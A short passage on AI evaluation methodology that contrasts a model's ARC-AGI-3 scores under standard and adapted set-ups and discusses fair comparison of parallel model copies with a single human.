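Software can also affect a score without any human help. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100 per cent with an adapted one. The lower figure is the right one for comparing the network with its rivals under the same conditions, while the higher one is right for judging whether any system built around it can solve the games, because a possibility proof allows the most favourable arrangement. The purpose of the test also matters when many copies of a model work in parallel. Such a system counts as deep learning because nearly all of its behaviour still comes from trained weights,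 but comparing it with a single educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues would, gives it the advantage of a team.
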